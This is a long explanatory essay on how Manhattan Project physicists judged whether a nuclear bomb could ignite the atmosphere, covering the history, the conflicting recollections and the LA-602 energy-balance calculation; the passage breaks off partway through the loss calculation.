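# The Manhattan Project's atmospheric ignition question and what it shows about racing under catastrophic risk

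## What was the fear that a bomb could ignite the atmosphere?

Atmospheric ignition is a hypothetical event in which the heat of a nuclear bomb starts a self-sustaining fusion reaction in the air, which spreads through the whole atmosphere and ends life on Earth. Physicists designing the American atomic bomb considered this possibility in the summer of 1942. They calculated that it would not happen, went on building, and exploded the first bomb in New Mexico on 16 July 1945, in the Trinity test. In August 1946, Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller set out the case against ignition in *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs*, a secret report from Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb. Historians often cite the report as LA-602.

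The "ignition" that people feared was a nuclear reaction in the air, not a fire of the kind that burns gas or paper. Understanding why this seemed possible, but also unlikely, takes a little physics.

### Why fusion needs heat

An atom consists of light electrons around a heavy nucleus. The nucleus contains protons, which carry a positive charge, and neutrons, which carry none. Ordinary burning rearranges only the electrons, while nuclear reactions change the nuclei and can release millions of times as much energy per atom.

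Fission splits heavy nuclei such as uranium, and fusion joins light ones. In both, the products weigh slightly less than what went in, and the missing mass is released as energy. In 1920 the English chemist Francis Aston discovered that four hydrogen nuclei are heavier than one helium nucleus. As physics.info's *Binding Energy* recounts, the astrophysicist Arthur Eddington argued that same year that the Sun could therefore shine by turning hydrogen into helium.

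Fission needs no heat, because a neutron has no charge and a uranium nucleus does not repel it. When the nucleus splits, it releases more neutrons that can split other nuclei, and this is the chain reaction inside an atomic bomb. The reaction cannot spread into the air, because air contains almost no uranium, and it stops once the bomb's metal has blown apart.

Fusion has an obstacle that fission lacks. Nuclei are positively charged, so they repel each other more strongly the closer they get, and they can fuse only if they come close enough for the short-range attraction that holds nuclei together to take over. Physicists call this repulsion the Coulomb barrier. Its strength at a given distance depends on the product of the two charges, which is 1 for two hydrogen nuclei, with one proton each, and 49 for two nitrogen nuclei, with seven each. Nuclei must collide at enormous speed to get over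 such a barrier, and heating a gas makes all its nuclei move faster. Quantum mechanics eases the requirement somewhat, since a nucleus can occasionally "tunnel" through a barrier that it lacks the energy to climb, but the chance of this falls steeply as the collision gets slower.

The cross section of two nuclei measures how likely they are to react when they meet. Physicists express it as an area, in units called barns. A large cross section means a big target and frequent reactions. In 1942, nobody had measured the cross section for two nitrogen nuclei.

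The question had no practical importance before the atomic bomb, because no device on Earth could heat air to anywhere near the temperatures needed for fusion. According to *Descriptions of Nuclear Explosions*, the remains of a fission weapon reach several tens of millions of degrees, compared with a maximum of about 5,000°C in a conventional explosive. An atomic bomb would, for an instant, expose the open air to temperatures otherwise found inside stars, where fusion occurs continuously.

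### What would count as ignition

A bomb might get hot enough to fuse a few nitrogen nuclei in its fireball without igniting the atmosphere. LA-602 examined the possibility of ignition, which its abstract, as quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, calls a "self-propagating chain of nuclear reactions".

A wood fire spreads under the same condition. A burning log lights the log beside it if it supplies heat faster than the second log loses it. A single log burning on a cold, windy night may well go out with most of its wood unburnt, because it loses heat faster than the fire produces it.

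The same is true of air. Suppose a bomb has heated a region of it. Fusion there releases energy, some of which stays in the region and keeps the nuclei moving fast, while other energy escapes to the surroundings. If the region gains more energy than it loses, it grows hotter and can heat the air next to it. The reaction keeps spreading only if each new region also gains more than it loses. Otherwise the air cools, fusion slows down, and the reaction dies out within a short distance of the bomb.

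This leaves two questions. Is there any temperature at which air would gain energy faster than it loses it, and could a bomb heat a large enough volume of air to that temperature? If the answer to either is no, the planet is safe. The physicists could therefore hope to settle the matter without knowing everything about nitrogen, by assuming the worst about the unmeasured reaction and checking whether the energy losses would still exceed the gains.

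Most of the energy is lost as X-rays. At these temperatures the electrons have come loose from their atoms, and whenever a nucleus deflects a passing electron, the electron gives off radiation called bremsstrahlung (German for "braking radiation"). A star produces this radiation too, but it keeps burning because its interior is opaque. Wiescher and Langanke (2024), in *Manhattan Project astrophysics*, point out that radiation takes millions of years to carry energy out of the Sun, so nuclei, electrons and radiation all settle at one temperature. Air is much less suited to burning like a star because the Earth's atmosphere is thin and transparent by comparison, which lets the energy escape.

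### Nitrogen in the air, hydrogen in the water

The physicists worried about two substances. The first was nitrogen, which makes up nearly four fifths of the air. Oxygen, the other main gas, has an unusually stable nucleus that can release comparatively little energy. The common nitrogen nucleus, nitrogen-14, breaks up more easily. Wiescher and Langanke explain that when two of these nuclei collide hard enough, their protons and neutrons should regroup into one heavy fragment and one light one. The outcome that releases the most energy is a magnesium nucleus and an alpha particle, which is a helium nucleus. The electric repulsion between the two nitrogen nuclei works against this reaction, because it is 49 times as strong as the repulsion between two hydrogen nuclei at the same distance.

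The second was hydrogen, which is present in both water vapour and the sea. In the air, a hydrogen nucleus might fuse with a nitrogen one. In the sea, hydrogen nuclei might fuse with each other, but ordinary hydrogen hardly ever does this, even in the centre of the Sun, because one of the two protons has to turn into a neutron during the brief encounter. The ocean is therefore less dangerous than it might seem from the fact that water is far denser than air and that hydrogen nuclei repel each other as weakly as any nuclei can. Deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen with a neutron already in its nucleus, fuses much more readily, but it makes up only about one in 6,000 of the hydrogen atoms in seawater.

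Deuterium also explains why the question came up when it did. By 1942 Teller was already thinking beyond the fission bomb to a weapon that would use one to start fusion in a mass of deuterium. He called it the Super, and it later became the hydrogen bomb. Working out whether a fission explosion can ignite deuterium leads naturally to the question of what else it can ignite. Wiescher and Langanke trace the worry about nitrogen to these deliberations. The fear arose from design work on a bigger bomb, not from a critic of the project or a safety review.

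### Fears before 1942

Scientists had been imagining a planet-wide nuclear accident for about forty years by then. Skulls in the Stars' *destroying the planet with science* (2009) quotes an account of Ernest Rutherford, the founder of nuclear physics, telling a Cambridge friend that "some fool in a laboratory might blow up the universe unawares." Rutherford said this when radioactivity was still a new subject. He meant it playfully, and his friend took it that way.

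Aston was more serious. He won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry for his work on the masses of atoms, and gave his Nobel lecture, *Mass Spectra and Isotopes*, in Stockholm on 12 December 1922. He said that if researchers ever found a way to release the energy in the atom, mankind would command powers beyond anything in fiction. But he also warned of a remote possibility that the energy would escape all control and detonate everything near it. All the hydrogen on Earth might then explode at once, and the success of the experiment would be "published at large to the universe as a new star" (quoted in *Francis William Aston Quotes*, Today in Science History).

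Thirteen years later, another chemistry laureate ended his lecture with a similar concern. Frédéric Joliot shared the 1935 prize with his wife, Irène Joliot-Curie, for making new radioactive elements, and his half of their lecture was titled *Chemical Evidence of the Transmutation of Elements* (1935). The French text of both halves, Joliot-Curie's *Conférence Nobel* (1935), closes with his forecast that researchers would one day bring about explosive transmutations, true chain reactions, which might release an enormous amount of usable energy. If the "contagion" spread to all the elements of the planet, he said, one could only anticipate the consequences with apprehension. He wondered whether novae, faint stars that suddenly flare up, might be examples of this process. He had no doubt that researchers would try to produce it anyway, and he hoped they would take the necessary precautions.

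Neither Aston nor Joliot could say how such a reaction would start or spread. Aston had a correct figure for the energy in hydrogen but no way to release it. Joliot guessed at chain reactions three years before anyone discovered fission, but he described them spreading from element to element without giving a mechanism. Both men were warning about what they didn't know, and nobody could have checked their warnings.

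Between 1935 and 1942 physicists became able to approach the question by calculation, largely because of work in astronomy. George Gamow, a Soviet émigré at George Washington University, had worked out how the chance of tunnelling depends on energy. In 1938 he and his colleague Teller combined this with the spread of speeds in a hot gas to calculate the rate of fusion inside a star. Hans Bethe, a refugee from Germany, independently used the same approach to explain what keeps the Sun burning. Wiescher and Langanke note that the 1946 report on the atmosphere relies on this method, with nitrogen in place of stellar hydrogen. Then, in the winter of 1938–39, news came from Germany that Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann had split uranium, which raised the prospect of something hot enough to test this theory of fusion rates.

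### The project and its people

The physicists who had fled Hitler cared a good deal that the discovery was German. In August 1939 Leo Szilard and Eugene Wigner, both Hungarian émigrés, drafted a letter for Albert Einstein to sign, warning President Roosevelt of a new type of bomb. Many of the scientists who joined the American effort believed that Germany had a head start and might well finish first. This belief turned out to be wrong, but officials acted on it. The proposal for large-scale work that Roosevelt approved on 17 June 1942 was justified partly by the danger of a German bomb. The resulting programme, the Manhattan Project, employed nearly 130,000 people at its peak and cost almost two billion dollars.

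Only a few of them dealt with the question of the atmosphere. J. Robert Oppenheimer, a theoretical physicist at Berkeley, led the 1942 discussions there and later directed Los Alamos. Teller, the Super's most persistent advocate, raised the alarm at those discussions. Bethe, who became head of the theory division at Los Alamos, thought a runaway reaction very unlikely. Konopinski did much of the detailed calculation, and Bethe remembered him as "a very good calculator" in a 1991 interview quoted by undefined314 on the Physics Forums website. Arthur Compton ran the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago, which was developing reactors to make plutonium, and Oppenheimer took the problem to him in the summer of 1942. Enrico Fermi, an Italian émigré whose neutron experiments Joliot had praised in that same Nobel lecture, built the first reactor under Compton. General Leslie Groves of the Army Corps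 of Engineers commanded the whole project from September 1942.

### A danger to everybody

Atmospheric ignition was a species-wide risk, meaning that it would have killed everyone, including the side that took the risk. Nearly all the risks taken in war leave someone to win. When a country loses an army or a city, its enemy benefits. If the air had ignited over New Mexico, Germans, Japanese and the people of every neutral country would have died along with Americans. An atomic bomb in Hitler's hands, which the project existed to prevent, would have been horrific, but it would have left survivors.

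Whether air can sustain such a reaction is a fixed physical fact, and later work showed that it cannot. Ignition at the Trinity test was therefore never a matter of physical chance. Any probability that someone assigned to it in 1942 reflected gaps in what physicists knew about nitrogen and about their own reasoning, and they had to decide despite those gaps.

They also decided in secret, without involving the public or the other governments whose citizens were exposed. The secrecy continued after the war. LA-602 remained classified until 1979, according to Wiescher and Langanke, and when Oak Ridge built an accelerator in the early 1950s to measure the nitrogen reaction, security rules kept the young experimenters from learning directly why anyone wanted the figure. So most of the people who could judge the danger were people whose work depended on the answer. This does not make their answer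 wrong, and it speaks well of them that they raised the question themselves. But people who study the present race to build advanced AI keep returning to the case because one side in a race had to judge a danger to everybody, on everyone's behalf and without telling them.

An objection like this reached the project only after the war. Before Hiroshima, hardly anyone outside the project knew there was anything to object to. In early 1946 the American military was preparing nuclear tests at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific, at least one of them under water. Percy Bridgman, who was about to win a Nobel Prize for his work on high pressures, wrote to Bethe to ask whether the sea might react. In the letter, which the historian Alex Wellerstein quotes on his Nuclear Secrecy Blog, Bridgman admitted that he knew little nuclear physics, but wrote that to an outsider the argument for "running even the slightest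 risk of such a colossal catastrophe appears exceedingly weak". Wellerstein thinks Bridgman feared less for the planet than for science, which the public might turn against if it learned that the safety assurances had rested on flimsy evidence. The letter went up to Groves, with no clear effect.

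## What happened between the summer of 1942 and the Trinity test?

The ignition question came up at a conference that Oppenheimer held at Berkeley in the summer of 1942, months before the Los Alamos laboratory opened. Robert Serber, a theoretical physicist and close friend of Oppenheimer, had moved to Berkeley that spring to work on the design of the bomb, and he took part in the conference. Serber (1992) describes it in detail in *The Los Alamos Primer*, a book built around the lectures he gave to newcomers at Los Alamos in April 1943. He lists Bethe, Teller, Konopinski, John Van Vleck, Felix Bloch and Richard Tolman among the participants. Their task was to judge independently whether a fission bomb was a reasonable possibility.

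The physicists soon decided that a fission bomb would work. Because of remaining gaps in the measurements, the bomb might have to be somewhat bigger or smaller than expected, but the gaps did not seem large enough to make it fail. As Serber tells it, everyone then treated fission as settled and wanted to discuss something more interesting, so Teller brought up the Super, a proposed hydrogen bomb. He arrived each morning with a new idea, and overnight Bethe would show what was wrong with it.

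One of these exchanges involved the same kind of reasoning as the question about the air. Teller had worked out how much energy his fusion fuel would release and how hot the gas would become, but Bethe pointed out that he had forgotten the radiation. Very hot matter fills with light, and if matter and light settle at one temperature, the energy in the light rises with the fourth power of that temperature. Doubling the temperature multiplies the energy in the light by sixteen, so most of the fusion energy would go into radiation instead of heating the fuel. Bethe also thought of a faster way for the fuel to lose energy. Fast electrons give up energy to the light they collide with, which the group called the inverse Compton effect.

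*Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, by the science writer John Horgan, contains the transcript of a 1991 interview in which Bethe described how the subject arose. Teller came into the office and asked what would happen to the air if an atomic bomb exploded in it. The group already expected a fission bomb to ignite the deuterium in the Super, and he wondered whether it could make nitrogen react as well. Bethe remembered "great excitement". He also said that in 1942 they thought deuterium might be very easy to ignite, and found out only later that it was very difficult. The alarm was therefore more reasonable that summer than it later seemed, because everyone in the room was overestimating how easily a bomb could start fusion.

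### Oppenheimer's journey to Michigan

Oppenheimer called atmospheric ignition a terrible possibility, according to Bethe, and took the question to his superior, Arthur Compton. Compton was also, as Wiescher and Langanke point out, the leading expert on how light scatters and how very hot atmospheres cool. He was on holiday with his wife and son at Otsego Lake in Michigan, so Oppenheimer telephoned to say he was coming and travelled east by train from Berkeley. Compton met him at the station, and they talked by the lake, where nobody could overhear them.

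Compton told this story in his 1956 memoir, *Atomic Quest*, fourteen years after the event. Philip Ball, in Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*, finds the telling a little odd because Compton begins as though Oppenheimer's group had just discovered fusion, which physicists had been discussing since the 1920s. Ball thinks Compton meant that the group had realised fusion might make a bomb. Compton then turns to the hydrogen in the sea and the nitrogen in the air.

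Accounts differ on what Compton and Oppenheimer decided. Wiescher and Langanke, citing Compton's book, write that the two men thought more experiments were needed to confirm that a runaway reaction would not happen. Ball writes that they saw no option but to continue, because the Germans might also be building a bomb, and that they would try to quantify the risk in the meantime. The novelist Pearl Buck gave a stricter version after interviewing Compton for *The American Weekly* in 1959. HotAir's *The fear that a nuclear bomb could ignite the atmosphere* (2019) relates her account, in which Compton told Oppenheimer that all work on the bomb should stop if there was even the slightest chance of the catastrophe.

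It matters a great deal whether they agreed to go on while others checked, or only if the check came out well. But all these versions go back to Compton, and Buck's article is a weak check on his book. Ball notes that many of her quotations from Compton repeat the 1956 text almost word for word, and he doubts how much of the interview took place. Serber's account gives no sign of a pause in the work. After the conference, Serber and Oppenheimer continued their discussions with Bethe and Teller in Chicago, and planning began for Los Alamos.

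Oppenheimer made the journey from Berkeley in 1942, but retellings often get this wrong. Ball dates it to July 1943 and has him set out from Los Alamos. By then Oppenheimer had been running Los Alamos for months, and Bethe had answered the question a year earlier. Bethe confirmed to Horgan that the year was 1942, Serber dates the Berkeley conference to that summer, and Wiescher and Langanke also give 1942, with Berkeley as the starting point. Christopher Nolan's film *Oppenheimer* (2023) wrongly has Oppenheimer take the problem to Einstein, who had no part in the project. *Oppenheimer, Bethe and the Doomsday Hypothesis* (Horgan, 2023) reports Nolan's explanation that everyone knows who Einstein is. It also reprints a comment by Wellerstein, who points out that Teller raised the danger to the atmosphere after presenting the Super, while in the film he proposes the Super much later. The film's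 order of events removes the reason anyone was thinking about fusion in the first place.

Serber remembered that Oppenheimer "made the big mistake" of raising the matter with Compton on the telephone, and that Compton didn't have the sense to keep quiet about it. Serber does not mention a journey, but the two accounts are compatible if he was remembering the call that arranged the visit.

### Hours or months?

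While Oppenheimer was away, Bethe did the calculations. He told Horgan that he had asked whether two nitrogen nuclei could penetrate each other and react, and had found it "just incredibly unlikely". He had been blunter in a 1982 interview, which Ball quotes in Nautilus: "I didn't believe it from the first minute." He had found unjustified assumptions in Teller's calculation, and would not have bothered to go to Michigan in Oppenheimer's place.

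Serber wrote that ignition was "a question only for a few hours". The physicist John Lestone later shortened this to one hour on a Los Alamos National Laboratory web page, where he says that Bethe went away, came back an hour later and said "rubbish". The page directs readers to *The Los Alamos Primer* for the anecdote. Serber tells it in the preface he wrote for the 1992 edition, fifty years after the conference, not in the 1943 lectures.

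Bethe's account implies that the worry lasted longer than a few hours. He thought that Teller was convinced very quickly, and that Oppenheimer was convinced after he returned from seeing Compton. The train from California to the Midwest took about two days each way, so Oppenheimer must have worried for most of a week. Compton worried for far longer. Bethe said that Compton never saw his calculation or Konopinski's much better ones, and that the idea was still "spooking in his mind" when he spoke to Buck. Buck's article also introduced the figure of three in a million.

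Besides his phrase about a few hours, Serber wrote that the question "somehow got into a document that went to Washington", and that every once in a while after that somebody would notice it and send it back down the hierarchy. "The thing never was laid to rest," he wrote. The two parts of his account are consistent because they concern different people. The handful of theorists who could follow Bethe's argument were satisfied within hours or days, but their superiors had to take the answer on trust, and some of them kept asking.

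### The calculations at Los Alamos

After Los Alamos opened in the spring of 1943, Teller gave the problem to Konopinski. Bethe thought Teller deserved much credit for having a very able man test the alarm Teller himself had raised. Bethe said in 1991 that Konopinski and a colleague wrote "one or two very good papers", but he didn't give dates.

One of these papers must be LA-602, dated 14 August 1946, thirteen months after Trinity. The other may be a report that Konopinski and Teller apparently wrote in 1943. Wellerstein says on his Nuclear Secrecy Blog that he has seen references to it as LA-001 but has never seen the report itself. He finds the number suspicious because it is so close to LA-1, the number of the *Primer*, which Serber confirms was the first technical document the laboratory issued. Someone may have numbered the 1943 report outside the usual series, or a later writer may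 have garbled the reference.

A letter from Teller is better evidence that the physicists had done some such work before the test. On 31 October 1945 he wrote to Fermi about the Super and dismissed the idea that it could ignite the atmosphere. He added that the risks had been greater at the first test because "our conclusions were based at that time on longer extrapolations from known facts". Teller evidently assumed that they had reached conclusions before July 1945. Wellerstein, who quotes the letter, warns that Teller had a reason to exaggerate. He was promoting the Super, and his new assurance would seem more solid if the earlier reasoning looked weak.

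Many accounts date the 1946 report to before the test. According to HotAir, for example, Teller and Konopinski announced their findings in it six months before Trinity. Ball's article gives no date for the report, so readers could easily take it for a wartime document. The error matters because the physicists did not yet have a finished written argument in July 1945. They had Bethe's 1942 estimate and whatever Konopinski and Teller had added to it at Los Alamos.

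The laboratory's official historian, the philosopher David Hawkins, seems to have given two opposite descriptions of how certain the physicists were. In his 1947 technical history, he wrote that science and common sense had assured "the impossibility of igniting the atmosphere". Much later he spoke to Daniel Ellsberg, a former nuclear war planner, who used the conversation in *The Doomsday Machine* (2017). According to a passage in *When Scientists Gambled with Mankind's Destruction* (2018), a Future and Cosmos blog post about Ellsberg's chapter on the subject, Hawkins told him firmly that before Trinity, Hiroshima and Nagasaki the physicists had never confirmed by calculation that the chance of ignition was zero. Hawkins added that even if they had, the experimentalists would have known that a calculation can contain a mistake or leave something out.

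Much of this conflict arises because the two statements concern different dates. Wellerstein notes that the official history essentially repeats the results of LA-602, so its confident sentence describes what physicists could argue after August 1946. Hawkins's remark to Ellsberg concerns July 1945. It also sets a very strict standard, since a calculation can make an event look extremely improbable without reducing its chance to zero.

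### The night of the test

At the Trinity site, Fermi made a joke of the question. Bethe recalled that Fermi, "just to relieve the tension", invited his colleagues to bet on whether the test would set the atmosphere on fire. Bethe thought a few people may have accepted. In Wellerstein's version, Fermi took bets on whether the bomb would destroy only New Mexico or the entire world, and his colleagues understood that he was joking.

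Ellsberg took Fermi's doubts more seriously. Future and Cosmos quotes him as writing that Fermi did not accept Bethe's assurance that ignition was impossible. The post also repeats a remark Ellsberg found in another source, in which Fermi says before the test that ignition would take a miracle and puts the chance of a miracle at about ten per cent. The remark is weak evidence of a real estimate, although the blogger treats it as one. It was relayed by several people, and a miracle with a one-in-ten chance sounds like the same dry humour as the wager. Bethe, who knew Fermi well, said that of course Fermi did not believe ignition was possible. Fermi may still have disliked the word "impossible", as a careful experimentalist might, while thinking the danger remote.

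James Conant's reaction to the test is harder to dismiss. Conant was a chemist and the president of Harvard, and he directed the government's wartime research from Washington with the engineer Vannevar Bush. He had expected a quick, bright flash, but a white light seemed to fill the sky and last for seconds. In his account of the test, which Wellerstein quotes on the Nuclear Secrecy Blog, Conant wrote that he instantly thought something had gone wrong. For a moment he believed the bomb had ignited the atmosphere, a danger his colleagues had once debated and had "jokingly referred to a few minutes earlier".

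The length of the flash also unsettled the physicist Isidor Rabi, who was watching from about ten miles away. Richard Rhodes quotes him in the introduction to Serber's book. Rabi felt that the light would last forever and wished it would stop, although he estimated that it lasted about two seconds. The flash lasted long enough for Conant to think again of the danger he had just heard people joking about.

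When Horgan asked Bethe whether the fate of the atmosphere had crossed his mind at Trinity, Bethe said that it had not, and that he had been completely certain it would not ignite. He was worried about the initiator, the small device that releases neutrons to start the chain reaction, because he had helped design it and it might not work. The contrast with Conant is unsurprising, since Bethe had done the calculation himself, while Conant was outside his own field and knew of the danger and its dismissal mainly from physicists.

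### What the participants said, and when

Most of the story rests on what people remembered long afterwards, and Bethe's comments show how much it can matter when a statement was made. In 1991 he laughed and called the idea "absolute nonsense". But eight months after Trinity, writing for the public in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Bethe (1946) had called concern about a chain reaction in the air or the sea "very well taken" and said the matter had to be examined in great detail. He may have been trying to be polite to worried readers, but he did not treat the question as silly.

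| Date | Source | What it indicates about the worry |
|---|---|---|
| July 1945 | Conant's account of the test | People joked about ignition minutes before the explosion, and Conant briefly believed that it had happened |
| October 1945 | Teller's letter to Fermi | Trinity carried more risk than the Super would, because the reasoning behind it was less secure |
| March 1946 | Bethe's article | The concern deserved a detailed answer |
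| 1947 | Hawkins's official history | Ignition was impossible |
| 1956 | Compton's *Atomic Quest* | The danger was grave enough for Oppenheimer to travel to Michigan |
| 1982 and 1991 | Bethe's interviews | He never believed in it, and others were soon convinced |
| 1992 | Serber's preface | It lasted a few hours among the physicists, but kept coming back from Washington |

Wellerstein suspects Bethe was sick of the subject by 1991. The radiation physicist H. C. Dudley had revived it in an alarming 1975 article, which Bethe rebutted. In the comment that Horgan reprints, Wellerstein suggests that Bethe was probably playing down both the effort that went into the problem and the concern that remained in 1945. He does not accept all of Ellsberg's argument, but he thinks Ellsberg shows that physicists at the time could not dismiss the idea as nonsense.

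Bethe also misremembered a date. He told Horgan that the story reached the public through an interview that Compton gave in perhaps 1947 or 1948, but the interview was in 1959, thirteen years after Bethe's own article on the subject. This error does not discredit what he said about the physics, but his account of how little anyone worried needs support from earlier documents. Documents from 1945 and early 1946 only partly support it. The people who wrote them did not expect the air to ignite, but they described the possibility as a question that had needed an answer.

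### Who was told

Ellsberg claims that the scientists kept the matter to themselves. According to a reader's comment on the Nuclear Secrecy Blog, he argues that there is no historical evidence that they ever told American civilian authorities about the danger, so they presumably decided among themselves that the risk was acceptable. The Future and Cosmos post makes the narrower claim that no record shows them informing any president.

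Serber's account doesn't necessarily contradict Ellsberg's. Serber could be right that the document went to Washington and that people there asked about it, even if Roosevelt never heard about the atmosphere. He was writing from memory and gave no title, date or recipient for the document. In the summer of 1942 "Washington" could easily have meant Bush and Conant, who were overseeing the bomb work, and from September it could also have meant Groves's office. A report to any of these men would have stayed inside the project.

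Conant's account is better evidence against the broad form of Ellsberg's claim. He was a civilian and a senior official, and he knew before the flash that physicists had once discussed the possibility. If he counts as a civilian authority, at least one such authority had heard of the danger. But he also helped lead the project, so he is a poor substitute for an outside judge. Neither his account nor Serber's shows that anyone told Roosevelt, Truman or the Secretary of War, Henry Stimson.

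The physicists did have a way to reach Stimson. In June 1945, a month before the test, he had a scientific panel consider whether a demonstration of the bomb could persuade Japan to surrender. Its members were Compton, Fermi, Oppenheimer and Ernest Lawrence, and the first three knew about the ignition question. The panel would have been a natural occasion to raise that question with Stimson, but the conclusion Rhodes quotes from its discussion concerns only the use of the bomb against Japan.

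A written statement about the danger did end up in the War Department's files, but Teller wrote it three months after the test, when the war was over. It was in a letter to Fermi, which Wellerstein found among the papers of Harvey Bundy and George Harrison, two of Stimson's aides, in a folder for that same scientific panel. Teller wrote that the first test had carried a greater risk than the Super would.

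The question had reached Groves by March 1946 at the latest, when Norris Bradbury, Oppenheimer's successor at Los Alamos, forwarded Bridgman's letter about the Bikini tests. Wellerstein wonders whether the letter prompted Konopinski, Marvin and Teller to write LA-602 that summer, though his only evidence is the timing. Bethe's article appeared two days after Bradbury forwarded the letter. Bethe opens by noting "much public discussion" of whether atomic bombs could start a chain reaction in the atmosphere, so Ball's statement that such fears were little known before Buck's article in 1959 needs some qualification. Few people outside the project, however, knew that its designers had considered the question in 1942.

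## How did the physicists show that air would not ignite?

LA-602 compares the rate at which fusion adds energy to a patch of very hot air with the rate at which radiation carries energy away. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller worked out both rates for an average nitrogen nucleus over a wide range of temperatures. They set out to show that the loss was larger at any temperature, so they did not need to know how hot a bomb would make the air.

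Nuclear physicists measure energy in millions of electronvolts, or MeV, where 1 MeV is the energy an electron gains in crossing a million volts. They also use MeV for temperature, which reflects the average energy of moving particles, and 1 MeV corresponds to about 12 billion degrees. A fission bomb reaches tens of millions of degrees, or a few thousandths of an MeV. The curves in LA-602 extend to about 10 MeV, or 116 billion degrees.

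### A policy of exaggeration

Konopinski and his colleagues had no measured cross section for nitrogen, so they adopted a policy of "exaggerating the dangers at any point which appears at all questionable" instead of guessing the most likely value. An upper limit on the energy gain is much easier to defend than a best estimate.

They applied this policy to the energy each reaction releases, the chance that two colliding nuclei react, and what happens to the energy afterwards. In their first comparison, they assumed that all the energy from fusion stays where the reaction took place, although some of it would escape. They also left out several effects that would have reduced the bomb energy available to the air, because they were not certain of them.

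Overstating the energy gain was safe, but overstating the loss would have hidden a danger, so the loss had to rest on well-understood physics. It also had some experimental support. According to Wiescher, in *The Manhattan Project and the Development of Nuclear Astrophysics*, physicists at the University of Notre Dame secretly ran an accelerator during the war to study how electrons and radiation affect matter. He writes that their results confirmed the energy losses that Arthur Compton had estimated, which later appeared in LA-602.

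### The gain from fusion

Konopinski and his colleagues counted every reaction between two nitrogen-14 nuclei as releasing 17.7 MeV. LA-602 gives this figure for the reaction that produces magnesium and an alpha particle, which releases the most energy of the reactions that could heat the air. Modern atomic masses give a slightly lower value, 17.2 MeV. The other reactions that could heat the air release less, such as about 10.5 MeV for the one that produces a carbon nucleus and an oxygen nucleus. Merging into a single silicon nucleus would release more, about 27 MeV, but this seldom happens, and gamma rays would carry the energy straight out of the hot region.

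Next they needed a cross section. They used the geometric one, which treats the nuclei as solid balls that react whenever they touch. According to *LLL Comments on the Ultimate Catastrophe* (Batzel, 1975), the electric repulsion between two nitrogen nuclei reaches about 8.6 MeV by the time they are close enough to fuse. Roger Batzel, who directed the Livermore weapons laboratory in California, wrote it in reply to Dudley's alarming article of that year. At 8.6 MeV, the centres of the nuclei are about 8.2 millionths of a nanometre apart. A circle with that radius has an area of 2.1 barns, which agrees with the 2 barns in LA-602.

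The geometric area is a sensible maximum for the nitrogen cross section because nuclei with enough energy to cross the barrier have wavelengths that are small compared with the distance at which they touch. Some other reactions, most famously those of slow neutrons, have cross sections far larger than the nucleus because a slow, light particle has a quantum wavelength much larger than its target. Wiescher calls the nitrogen estimate crude but most likely a reliable upper limit, and later measurements came out below it.

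With these assumptions the energy gain per nitrogen nucleus is

gain = ½ × N × ⟨σv⟩ × 17.7 MeV

Here N is the number of nitrogen nuclei in a cubic centimetre of air (about 4 × 10¹⁹), σ is the cross section, and v is the speed at which two nuclei approach each other. The angle brackets mean an average over all the speeds in a hot gas. The factor of one half is there because each reaction uses up two nuclei.

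At a temperature of 1 MeV, two nitrogen nuclei approach each other at about 5,900 kilometres per second on average, or 2 per cent of the speed of light. With a target area of 2 barns, a nucleus would have a reaction about once every 21 microseconds. Its half share of the energy is 8.85 MeV, so it gains 0.42 MeV per microsecond. Speed increases with the square root of temperature, and so does the gain:

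gain = 0.42 × √T MeV per microsecond, with T in MeV

This is the more pessimistic of the two versions in LA-602. It keeps the cross section at 2 barns even for slow collisions, as though the electric repulsion made no difference. The other version also uses 2 barns for collisions with energies above the barrier, but below it multiplies the cross section by the probability of tunnelling, using Gamow's theory. That probability is roughly one in 75,000 at half the barrier's energy and below one in 100 trillion at a quarter.

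The table below shows how much difference the barrier makes. Its last column leaves out tunnelling, so the gain in LA-602's second version lies between the last two columns.

| Temperature | Collisions with enough energy to cross the barrier | Gain with a constant 2 barns (MeV per microsecond) | Gain from those collisions alone (MeV per microsecond) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 MeV (12 billion degrees) | 0.2% | 0.42 | 0.0007 |
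| 3 MeV (35 billion degrees) | 22% | 0.73 | 0.16 |
| 5 MeV (58 billion degrees) | 49% | 0.94 | 0.46 |
| 10 MeV (116 billion degrees) | 79% | 1.33 | 1.05 |

Practically no collisions cross the barrier at the temperatures a fission bomb reaches. At 50 million degrees, Gamow's formula gives a fusion rate roughly a hundred powers of ten lower than the constant cross section does. A calculation limited to those temperatures would therefore have been very short. LA-602 is longer because its argument was meant to hold for any bomb, including Teller's Super.

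### Why other reactions add little

A bomb exploded over the sea could raise clouds of steam, which contains hydrogen. Nitrogen nuclei repel hydrogen nuclei, or protons, far less than they repel each other. Konopinski and his colleagues still concluded that protons could not add much to the energy they had already attributed to reactions between nitrogen nuclei. They expected a proton and a nitrogen nucleus to have a geometric cross section of only about 1 barn, and their reactions release less energy than those between nitrogen nuclei. A proton that joins nitrogen-14 makes oxygen-15 and releases about 7 MeV, mostly as gamma rays, which would escape. A proton can also react with nitrogen-15 to make carbon and an alpha particle, but fewer than four in every thousand nitrogen nuclei are nitrogen-15.

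The products of nitrogen fusion might also react. This would be more worrying if each reaction released several particles that each caused another reaction, as neutrons do in uranium. Experiments had found that neutrons and alpha particles were more likely to react with nitrogen at certain energies, but even at these peaks the cross section was only about an eighth of a barn, one sixteenth of what LA-602 assumed for two nitrogen nuclei. The argument about protons from steam also applies to the protons that nitrogen fusion produces.

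In the sea, a proton can also fuse with oxygen. Wiescher explains that this reaction releases little energy and has an extremely small cross section, which is why the ocean did not ignite even though water is about a thousand times denser than air.

### The loss through electrons

Fusion in the hot air produces fast nuclei, which share their energy with other nuclei and with electrons. The electrons then radiate energy out of the hot region as bremsstrahlung.

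The first step, in which nuclei pass energy to electrons, is slow. A moving object passes on energy most efficiently when it hits something of similar mass, and a nitrogen nucleus is about 25,000 times as heavy as an electron. As Wiescher and Langanke explain, the nuclei therefore settle quickly at their own temperature, while the electrons stay much cooler. LA-602 calls these the nuclear temperature and the electron temperature.

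The electrons warm up until they radiate energy as fast as the nuclei supply it. If they were any hotter, they would radiate more than they received and cool down. Konopinski and his colleagues therefore found the electron temperature by setting the two rates equal.

For slow electrons, the loss per nitrogen nucleus is approximately

loss = 1.7 × √Tₑ MeV per microsecond

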